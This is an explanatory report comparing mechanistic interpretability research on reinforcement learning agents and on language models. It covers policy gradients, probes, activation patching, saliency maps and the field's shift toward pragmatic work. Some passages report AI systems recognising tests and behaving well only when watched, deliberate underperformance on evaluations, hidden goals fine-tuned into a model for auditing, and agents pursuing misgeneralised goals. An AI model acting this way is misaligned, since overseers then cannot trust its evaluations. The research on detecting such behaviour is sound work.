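# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement learning agents compared with language models

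## Reinforcement learning agents and how their networks are studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine what a network does, so reading the code reveals very little about why the network gave a particular output. Researchers instead look inside the trained network for parts with a recognisable function. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call this reverse engineering and describe its goal as a complete account of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

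Most mechanistic interpretability research is on language models. A smaller body of work is on agents that learned to play games, cross mazes or control robots through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The methods overlap a good deal, but the training differs, and this affects what researchers can infer from a structure they find inside a network.

### Reward, return, policy and value

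An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$, such as the positions of the player and the walls. The agent takes an action $A_t$, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$. The designer relies on the reward, rather than written rules, to produce good play. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a maze that gives a reward of −1 for every step, which favours the shortest path. A sparser scheme for the same maze might give +100 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle.

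Training aims at the total reward over time, the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting alone therefore gives an agent a slight incentive to finish sooner.

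The policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Here it is always a neural network with weights $\theta$. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy from there. Many agents see only part of the state, as a robot does through its camera, so the network takes an observation as input instead of the full state.

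How does a reward change the weights? The simplest recipe is to run the policy, note the returns, and make the actions that came before high returns more probable. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this kind, follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta) \,\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the start of an episode. The return $G_t$ includes every later reward, so the algorithm waits until the episode has ended, then goes back over its steps and for each one moves the weights by $\alpha\, G_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$, with $\alpha$ a small learning rate.

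One of Santana's exercises can be done by hand. A four-legged robot on a track with gaps gets a single sensor reading $x$ and either walks or jumps. It jumps with probability $p = \sigma(wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Start with $w = 1.0$, $b = -2.0$ and a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. At $x = 3$, the chance of a jump is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Suppose the robot jumps and earns +1. The gradient of $\ln p$ is $(1-p)x \approx 0.81$ for $w$ and $1-p \approx 0.27$ for $b$, so $w$ rises to 1.081 and $b$ to −1.973. The next time the sensor reads 3, the chance of a jump is 0.78. If the robot had instead walked and earned −1, the same rule would have raised the chance of a jump to 0.85. This correction is larger because walking was the less probable action, and the log-probability of an improbable action is more sensitive to the weights.

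Returns are noisy, so one lucky episode makes every action in it more probable, including the bad ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, usually a learned estimate of the value function, from the return and multiply the gradient by the difference, $G_t - \hat v(S_t)$. If the estimate for $x = 3$ was already +1, a jump that earns +1 doesn't change the policy. Actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value estimate together, often using one network with two output heads. The network in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, has shared layers that feed a policy head and a value head.

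### How this differs from predicting the next word

A language model spends the first and longest phase of its training on a fixed body of text, where it learns to give high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. Each update changes the agent's actions, which change the states it visits and therefore the data for the next update. In the formula above, the subscript of the expectation represents this dependence. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the policy gradient theorem remarkable because one can compute the gradient without differentiating through the distribution of states, although that distribution still changes as the agent learns.

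Researchers studying a trained agent have no corpus to draw inputs from, so they usually run the agent and record what it encounters. Such a sample contains few of the situations that the policy has learned to avoid. A maze agent may also choose among only four moves, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to infer much about the agent's middle layers from its output probabilities. However, agents often have a value head, which estimates expected future reward and which ordinary language models lack.

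### Four training regimes

The term "reinforcement learning agent" is used for networks with quite different training histories. These differences matter because the same finding can be surprising in one network and almost expected in another.

In model-free reinforcement learning, the network learns from reward, without a simulator to consult or a search procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as learning the best actions directly from interaction, without an extra model of the environment. REINFORCE and most actor-critic methods are model-free. If such a network turns out to contain a plan, it did not learn to plan by copying worked examples, because its training data had none.

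AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns from a tree search as well as from reward. Its network outputs move probabilities and a value, and the search, a separate program that has the rules of the game, uses both to try out hundreds of continuations before each move. Training pulls the move probabilities towards the moves the search explored most, and the value towards the final result of the game. The program plays against itself, so reward enters through wins and losses, but the policy learns by copying the search, and Murphy accordingly classifies AlphaZero as model-based. Look-ahead inside such a network is some evidence of what copying a search can teach a network, but weaker evidence of what reward can teach it.

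Imitation learning trains a network on an expert's demonstrations and needs no reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the expert's action in each state. This is nearly the same as next-word prediction, including the use of a fixed dataset. A well-known weakness is that a small mistake can carry the policy into a state that no demonstration covers, where a second mistake is more likely. Vision-language-action policies, which are robot controllers built on models that process images and text, usually learn this way, so they are reinforcement learning agents only in a loose sense.

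Reinforcement learning can also be applied to a pretrained language model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the correspondence: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the model's predicted distribution is the policy, and a second network, the reward model, scores the response. The formal setup is the same as in the maze problem, but the network has already learned from pretraining. A structure found after reinforcement learning may therefore predate it, and only a comparison with the pretrained model can settle whether it does. Often there is also no value head. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives REINFORCE and GRPO as examples of methods that need no explicit value function. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the group's average.

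### What there is to find inside

Three network designs are common. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image or board, so a wall detector works wherever the wall is, and the network's internal activity keeps the layout of the board. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. As Murphy explains, this suits agents that see only part of their surroundings, because the hidden state can summarize past observations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a whole sequence at once and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. Some agents are also transformers, and the Sokoban network is both convolutional and recurrent.

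In every design, an input produces a set of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Bereska and Gavves also require that a feature cannot be divided into simpler independent factors. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as combining "wall on the left" and "goal on the left" to produce "go round".

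It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Often it doesn't, and Bereska and Gavves mention the possibility of a single neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The review reproduces a toy model by Elhage and colleagues in which a network squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and then tries to recover it:

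$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose five features share two neurons, as five arrows of length 1 spaced evenly round a circle. Switch one on. Its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far ones read −0.81. ReLU wipes out the far ones and a bias of −0.31 wipes out the neighbours, at the price of a fainter true reading of 0.69. So far so good. Now switch on two features that are not neighbours. The recovered list misses both of them and reports the one in between, which is off. The arrangement pays only when features are rare enough that such collisions seldom happen, and in the toy model overlap does increase as the features become sparser. With more neurons there is far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with their number.

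The most contested structures in agents are plans, search and look-ahead, which all concern the future. A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented only if a simple model can decode it from the activations and editing the activations changes the agent's later actions to match. Search requires the network to generate several full or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the best. An agent can therefore have a plan without searching, like a commuter who follows the same route every morning. Look-ahead is used more loosely in the literature. In this report it means that the network computes something about a future state, such as where a piece will stand two moves on, and that the result affects the present action. A policy can also produce long, sensible sequences of moves without a plan, search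 or look-ahead, if each state triggers the right next step.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A hypothetical agent helps illustrate the differences. It starts at one end of a five-square corridor in a small gridworld. The corridor forks at the other end, and each arm leads to a door, one open and one shut. A reward of +1 lies behind the open door. The agent sees the whole grid from the start, has a recurrent network, and was trained with a model-free method. It turns the right way in 99 levels out of 100. Does the network choose the turn at the start and store that choice until the fork, or does it compute the turn only at the fork?

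The agent's score is consistent with both explanations. A better behavioural test switches which door is open while the agent is halfway up. If the agent walks to the door that used to be open, something stored the earlier choice. If it walks to the newly open door, the result is inconclusive, because a network with a plan could have revised it. Behavioural tests can rule out some explanations but seldom leave only one. Bereska and Gavves note their advantage, which is that they work on any model, even one whose internals are secret. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that studying only inputs and outputs may also miss important behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

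Probes provide correlational evidence. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read one property from the activations, predicts the coming turn from the first step with 99% accuracy. This may not be evidence of a plan, because the open door is visible on the board and the turn almost always follows it. A probe for "will turn left" may only be detecting that the left door is open. Testing the probe on levels where both doors are open would help, since the board no longer determines the turn. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that one can train a successful probe on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. In a real agent, the Sokoban network, a probe for the agent's own direction of movement reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy)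 of 72.3 out of 100, but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases on average.

To test whether the probe's "left" direction influences the turn, the experimenter takes a level with the right door open, adds the direction to the activations at the first step, and lets the agent run. In 80 runs out of 100 the agent turns left and walks into a shut door, while a random vector of the same length has no effect, so the direction does influence the turn. But the edit may have changed the network's record of which door is open, with the rest of the network then computing the turn as usual. A direction fitted on levels with two open doors would be much harder to explain this way. Large edits can also push the network into states it never reaches by itself, where odd behaviour proves little. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying in activations from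 another real run, though it can only reveal what differs between the two runs. A failed edit is weak evidence too, because networks sometimes have backup components, and this one might recompute the turn at the fork.

An explanation from weights would give the mechanism. For example, it might show that one convolutional filter responds to a gap in a wall, a few recurrent connections hold its output for five steps, and a set of output weights connects that stored signal to the action "left". This explanation would also predict behaviour in untested levels, where the agent should be drawn to a gap in the wall even if there is no door behind it. Researchers can also replace the parts with handmade ones and check that the behaviour survives, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the curve detectors of an image network (cited by Sharkey and colleagues). These explanations take a lot of work and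 cover only the piece of the network and the task that someone chose to examine. A circuit can match the full network on average over a task and still fit individual inputs badly. There is also no agreed standard for how much is enough, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems.

The ranking is based on what each kind of evidence can establish at its best. A well-designed swap of the doors is still better evidence than a careless edit, and an account of the weights is useless if it fails to predict behaviour.

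If all of this succeeds, and the activations represent the turn from the first step and cause the agent to make it at the fork, then the agent has a plan. To show that it also searches, researchers would give it levels where both doors are open and lead to unequal rewards, then check whether the activations represent both routes at the same time, each with its own estimated value. Raising the lower estimate enough should then make the agent turn the other way.

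## Why most of the research is on language models

Sharkey and colleagues judge that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered just three families of network: convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. These families do not include reinforcement learning agents. BERT and GPT models are both transformers, but BERT models learn by filling in missing words and GPT models by predicting the next one.

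Most of the methods that Barez, Wu and colleagues survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) came out of research on transformers that generate text. They think other designs need attention too, including convolutional networks, recurrent networks and diffusion models (which produce an output by removing noise in steps). They don't list reinforcement learning agents, perhaps partly because the list goes by architecture and reinforcement learning is a way of training. But many agents use convolutional or recurrent networks, so the need for attention extends to them. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports relatively little work in robotics, and names two earlier studies and a survey of interpretability for reinforcement learning policies.

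These are judgements rather than counts of papers, made by people who often work on language models themselves and may have missed agent research published in robotics venues. But no review in this group contradicts them.

### From image models to text

The field began before language models became its main subject. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Other researchers examined recurrent networks that read text, and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues trace the modern field to a series of feature visualisation studies in the online journal *Distill* from 2017 and to the "Circuits" programme of Olah and colleagues in 2020, which treated a trained image network, InceptionV1, as a collection of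 understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. *Understanding RL Vision*, also published in 2020, studied an agent that plays a platform game.

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the circuits approach to transformers. Olah co-wrote both papers, so to some extent the same people changed subject. Research on language models then grew quickly. Researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in 2022, and a circuit that works out which person a sentence refers to in 2023. By mid-2024 they were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

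Sharkey and colleagues connect this line of research with networks such as Inception and GPT-3, which generalised so well that researchers wanted to know how they solved whole classes of problems. The dates support this explanation, since the transformer work of 2021 came before ChatGPT. The popularity of chatbots therefore cannot have started the shift to language models, although it may explain why the shift lasted. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for a podcast in 2025, says the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Most of the researchers now in the field thus arrived when transformers were already the usual thing to study.

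### What keeps the attention there

Probably the best reason to focus on language models is that they are the systems companies deploy and large numbers of people use. If a model that writes a company's software starts to insert security holes, explaining its internals has direct practical value, which explaining a maze agent does not. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that real examples of problems once only hypothesised were starting to appear, and that he wanted to use interpretability to establish whether they were cause for concern.

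However, deployment justifies only some of the existing research. Much of the best-known circuit work is on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, or on toy transformers that do arithmetic, and people depend on these no more than on a maze-solving agent. Deployed language models also increasingly act over many steps, while Sharkey and colleagues point out that current research mostly explains predictions at a single step. Deployment is therefore also a reason to study some of the questions that arise in agents.

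Language models are easier to study partly because text is easy to read. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model continues with "Mary", and a researcher can measure this behaviour as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Swapping a name gives a second input for comparison. Barez and colleagues note that many studies use the predicted next token in this way, for instance "yes" or "no" after a malicious request.

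An agent's actions are readable too, and subtracting the score for "right" from the score for "left" works just as well. The small number of moves mainly limits the logit lens, a popular method that passes a middle layer's activations through the output head to see what the network would output at that point. In a language model, the highest-scoring words may be related to what the layer is computing, but none of a maze agent's moves corresponds to a key or a wall.

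Readable output is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the computation readable. Sharkey and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that writes like a person also thinks like one. They cite a model 1% the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next token better than people do, which suggests that it does something people don't. They also cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform. Its inputs and outputs were clear, but researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

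Shared tools make language models more convenient to study. Nearly all prominent language models are transformers, so software written for one usually works on another with few changes. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, lets researchers record and overwrite activations at named points in GPT-style models. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma models, so other researchers don't have to train their own. Both are of little direct use for studying reinforcement learning agents. A sparse autoencoder is fitted to the activations of one particular network, so researchers studying a maze agent would need to train a new one.

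The obstacle is the extra work, though, and researchers have done such work for other architectures. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and knowledge editing, with varying success, to Mamba and RWKV, which process text with a recurrent state instead of standard attention. Language models are also becoming less uniform, so the standard tools need adapting for some of them too. Many recent ones are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few small subnetworks out of 8, 256 or even more. If a researcher patches an activation in one such layer, the routers in later layers may choose different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched information from the effect of the change of experts.

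Language models are also easier to obtain. Many have open weights that anyone can download, while the choice of well-known agents is smaller. It includes Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's approach, and a researcher who needs a small agent can train one. The greater benefit of open weights is probably that many groups can study the same network. Two groups that each train their own maze agent may reach different conclusions and both be right, because their agents differ, but if they disagree about GPT-2 Small, at least one has made a mistake or they have asked different questions.

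Finally, skills and results accumulate where people already work. Nanda has told newcomers that reinforcement learning was plausibly a bad first project, partly because there was less earlier work to build on. That is a sound reason for a newcomer, but for the field as a whole it is closer to convenience, because there would be more earlier work on agents if more people had started there. Money may also reinforce the focus on language models. Sharkey and colleagues say that private-sector research teams strongly influence the field, and the largest of these teams belong to companies that sell language models.

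### Nanda's case for studying agents

Nanda was keen for someone to try. In December 2022 he began a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the ninth of which is about reinforcement learning. He warned that his expertise was in language models and that these were "fairly uninformed takes".

He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, was fairly likely to involve a large component of reinforcement learning. He also thought that training a system to find creative ways of earning reward was particularly likely to make it dangerous, since it might learn to seek power or deceive people as a means to its goal. Yet most research on these risks was speculative or looked only at behaviour. Looking inside agents might reveal whether they represent goals, form plans or simulate other agents,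 and whether they model their environment at all or just use many learned rules of thumb.

He knew of two main attempts to reverse engineer such systems, McGrath and colleagues' work on AlphaZero and the platform-game study. He thought progress was possible because an agent is a neural network like any other, but he expected it to be harder than usual. One difficulty was training, because the value of a move depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If a plan has five steps and only the last one earns a reward, the first step is worthless until the agent can carry out the other four. A researcher studying how a circuit formed therefore has to track how the value of a move changes during training.

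Size may be another reason most of the research is on language models. Nanda recommended training the smallest network that could do the task, but noted that small language models had generally been easier to interpret than large ones, while small image models had been harder. Many small agents process pixels with convolutional networks. If they resemble small image models in this respect, choosing a smaller network could make the agent harder to interpret. He suggested starting with discrete states and actions, in tasks where the agent needs no memory, and looking for pairs of nearly identical situations in which it acts differently. Such pairs are well suited to activation patching.

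One of the problems Nanda proposed is an experiment that would help separate the effects of reward from the effects of the task. A researcher trains one agent by reward, trains a second network to copy its outputs, and looks for the same circuits in both. Nanda guessed that the circuits would be similar, but that the original would also contain "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and had since become obsolete. If he is right, agents are hard to interpret partly because they contain parts that no longer affect how they play.

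Researchers had taken up several of the 21 numbered problems by July 2024:

- Problem 8.14 was to look for planning in model-free agents like those of Guez and colleagues, which had shown some signs of it. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.
- Problem 8.5 was to explain a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Mini and colleagues (2023) examined a maze agent of this kind.
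- Problem 8.8 was about decision transformers, which learn from recorded play to choose actions that fit a requested total reward. Bloom and Colognese (2023) studied one.
- Problems 8.1 and 8.4 were about Leela Chess Zero, and Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for look-ahead in it.
- Problem 8.10 was to compare a language model trained on human feedback with an ordinary one. A post of April 2023 made a start on models of this type with TransformerLens.

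This is a fair response to one post, but far more work on language models came out over the same period. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves, who cite several of these studies, still called reinforcement learning a crucial frontier. They reasoned that models trained only to predict text were relatively safe, that reinforcement learning tends to create agents by default, and that the next generation of AI might depend on it. Since then the two subjects have partly merged, because developers now use reinforcement learning on their leading language models. This makes reinforcement learning more important, but it also means researchers can study it without leaving language models.

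### The pragmatic turn

By 2025 Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking, and in Wiblin's summary he considered that ambition "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain how his team at Google DeepMind turned away from complete reverse engineering. They want most projects to have a "North Star" (a goal that matters for the safety of AGI) and a proxy task (something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal).

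In their main example, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Without a complete account of the model, researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) drew on the same case, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

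For open-ended research, Nanda and colleagues recommend settings that resemble future systems, such as models that reason at length, deception in deployed models, and the effects of fine-tuning. They leave out toy models, GPT-2 Small and models deliberately built with a flaw, because they argue that these are so far from frontier systems that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. They still allow such projects, but hold them to a higher standard.

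The post does not discuss small game-playing agents, but research on them would have difficulty meeting its standard. A maze agent is further from a frontier model than GPT-2 Small is, since it does not use language and is usually not a transformer. A project on one would need a convincing connection to safety and a matching proxy task. Nanda and colleagues also say that findings about a model far from future systems are seldom useful in themselves, and that their value lies in showing which methods work. On this view, the discovery that a Sokoban agent plans is of limited interest. The important questions are whether the methods used to detect the plan are better than simple alternatives, and whether they would detect one in a language model.

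One of their criteria does favour agents. They advise researchers to prefer neglected settings, where easy discoveries remain, and every review describes agents as neglected. But their own example is reasoning models, and their programme studies reinforcement learning mainly in language models. For example, they read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model showed some awareness of being tested.

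Much of the case for studying language models depends on the assumption, made in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. Nanda and colleagues accept that anyone who expects something very different has less reason to follow them. A reply under the post objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded this point. They want some of the field to follow its curiosity, but think that researchers already do so more than its value warrants because they enjoy it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University website, makes a similar but milder appeal for work on problems that matter, not only on toy problems that show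 off a method.

### What small agents offer

An agent in a game has a reward that its designer wrote down and actions that anyone can watch. One example from Nanda's 2022 list is CoinRun, in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still went to the end of the level but otherwise played correctly.

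This agent's goal was not observable from the start, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" produced the same behaviour as long as the coin stayed put. But the researchers knew exactly what the agent had been rewarded for, and they could build levels in which the two goals led to different places. Anyone who claims to have found the goal inside the network can predict what the agent will do in such a level and check the same day.

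Goals are less clear in language models, and whether these models have goals at all is one of the open questions in Nanda and colleagues' post. To create a case with a known answer, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a hidden goal into a language model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. This is a useful test, but Nanda and colleagues are cautious about models constructed in this way. In both kinds of network, getting a known answer seems to mean giving up some realism, although the CoinRun agent at least acquired its unintended goal through ordinary training.

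Research on small agents can be criticized as what Bereska and Gavves call streetlight interpretability, or testing methods only under ideal conditions. A method that finds the goal of a maze agent may well fail on a model with billions of parameters. Failures are somewhat more informative. If a method cannot find a goal in a small network when researchers already know where to look, they have less reason to trust it when it finds no hidden goal in a language model. Even this inference isn't certain, because the method may rely on something that only transformers have.

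Sharkey and colleagues also object that a field that studies mostly transformers doesn't distinguish findings about one type of model from findings about neural networks in general. Suppose that every language model studied so far represents some property as a direction in its activations. The cause could be the transformer architecture, next-word prediction or something about text. Studying ten more language models wouldn't show which, because they share all three. A convolutional agent trained by reward shares none of them, so if it also uses directions, none of the three is necessary. If it doesn't, any of them could be the cause, and researchers need closer comparisons, such as testing a transformer agent or using Nanda's pairing of an agent with its copy.

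The pragmatic position also depends on some of this research, because nobody could identify topics that stay relevant across architectures by studying transformers alone. Nanda and colleagues suggest such topics, including superposition, for people who doubt that AGI will resemble a language model.

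## Attribution and feature visualisation in agents that see pixels

Many reinforcement learning agents, like image classifiers, process a grid of pixels with a convolutional network. Researchers trying to explain these agents therefore borrowed methods from work on classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affect an output. Attribution divides the credit for an output among pixels or among the activations of a hidden layer. Feature visualisation searches for images that strongly activate one part of the network.

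### Saliency maps of Atari agents

For a classifier, the simplest saliency map is a gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the score for "robin" and $x_i$ the brightness of one pixel. The saliency of the pixel is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. For agents, researchers replaced the class score with the scores of the actions, but the resulting maps were hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) explains that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce something that no longer looks like a real image, so the map may reflect changes that could never happen in the game.

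An alternative is to remove information from part of the image and measure how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus had covered parts of photographs with a grey square, but a square adds edges of its own, which might, for example, raise a classifier's score for "elephant". Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region instead:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

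Here $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at position $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. If the ball in Pong is at $(i,j)$, the blur makes its position less certain. The saliency of that position is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ gives the action scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same run of frames with the last one blurred at $(i,j)$. If the blur changes three action scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the saliency is 1. Using the value estimate in place of the action scores gives a second map, for which a classifier has no equivalent.

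Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to actor-critic agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders better than people. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent was setting up the shot, saliency was concentrated on its own paddle, with very little on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. This reading of the map is plausible, though changing the opponent's behaviour would test it more directly.

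They also tested the saliency maps on networks that had been given a known shortcut. At the top of each frame, they added a few "hint pixels" that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and they trained the networks to predict that move. Control networks got random hints. The two groups looked the same in play, but the saliency maps distinguished them in all three games. In a separate comparison, 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% picked the control agent, and after also seeing the saliency maps, 58.1% did.

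The hint-pixel result is good evidence that the method can find *where* the relevant information is. However, these networks learned by imitation, and a planted cue in a fixed corner is easier to interpret than a moving ball. Knowing the location is also not enough to determine what the network computes from the information there.

Saliency maps can also give clues to why an agent plays badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, and several partly trained agents kept running into the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then examined the reward and found no direct penalty for being caught.

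### Testing the explanations

People usually want a saliency map to help explain an agent's behaviour, as well as show which parts of the image matter. In Breakout, for example, agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. If the map highlights the tunnel, people might infer that the agent aims at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional experimental evidence.

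Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on actor-critic agents. They used a version of the Atari games whose internal state they could change, so every altered frame was one the game could produce. They also compared three types of map, based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

- In Breakout, they moved the pattern of bricks sideways. An agent that had learned about tunnels in general should show high saliency wherever the tunnel is. Saliency on the tunnel instead weakened or strengthened with its position, even when they moved the ball and paddle as well.
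- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The total reward changed by different amounts, while saliency on the score stayed almost the same.
- Enemies close to the player in Amidar seemed more salient than distant ones, which would fit an agent that had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had little or no correlation. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency either.

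In the third case, the pattern people thought they saw wasn't there. The other two cases are weaker evidence against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may have learned about a tunnel in only one place, in which case the map was accurate and the human explanation was too general. The Amidar maps correctly indicated that the score affected play, since changing it reduced the agent's reward, but they could not show what the agent used it for. These cases fit Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. Their tests covered two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often explanations from saliency maps fail.

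In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) gave agents an attention module that produces saliency maps during play without lowering the agents' scores. This removes the need to choose a blur or a mask, but researchers still have to guess why a region matters.

### Attribution to a hidden layer

Starting from a layer that already represents objects can get closer to the "why". *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this with an agent that plays CoinRun, a coin-collecting game with randomly generated levels. The agent is a convolutional network trained for about 2 billion time steps with PPO, a model-free actor-critic method. It has no memory and receives a single 64 × 64 image with the agent's velocity painted into the top left corner. It outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate. Because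 the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

Their method of attribution, integrated gradients, already existed for other deep networks. Split the value function at a hidden layer, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A$ computes the layer's activations from the image and $F$ is the rest of the network. A simple attribution would multiply each activation by the gradient of $F$ at that point. But the gradient may be different when the activation is smaller, so integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

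$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

Suppose the layer has just two activations, 1.5 for "coin" and 0.5 for "long wall", and $F$ is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the gradient is zero and the simple method attributes nothing to either activation. Along the line from zero to these activations, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.75 for the coin and 0.25 for the wall. These add up to 1, the difference between the actual output and the output at zero. The attributions always sum to this difference, $V(x) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news".

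The layer they chose has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of activations from one filter. That is too many to follow on screen, so they reduced the number with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as researchers had done for image classifiers. They recorded a few thousand observations and made a table $X$ with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. NMF approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

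$$X \approx UH, \qquad U, H \ge 0$$

where each row of $H$ is a direction in the space of channels and $U$ gives the strength of each direction at each position. Factorising the activations already gave meaningful directions. Factorising the attributions, with positive and negative parts in separate rows, worked better, because an attribution also depends on whether a response affects the value. In one example, four directions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

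### What the features respond to

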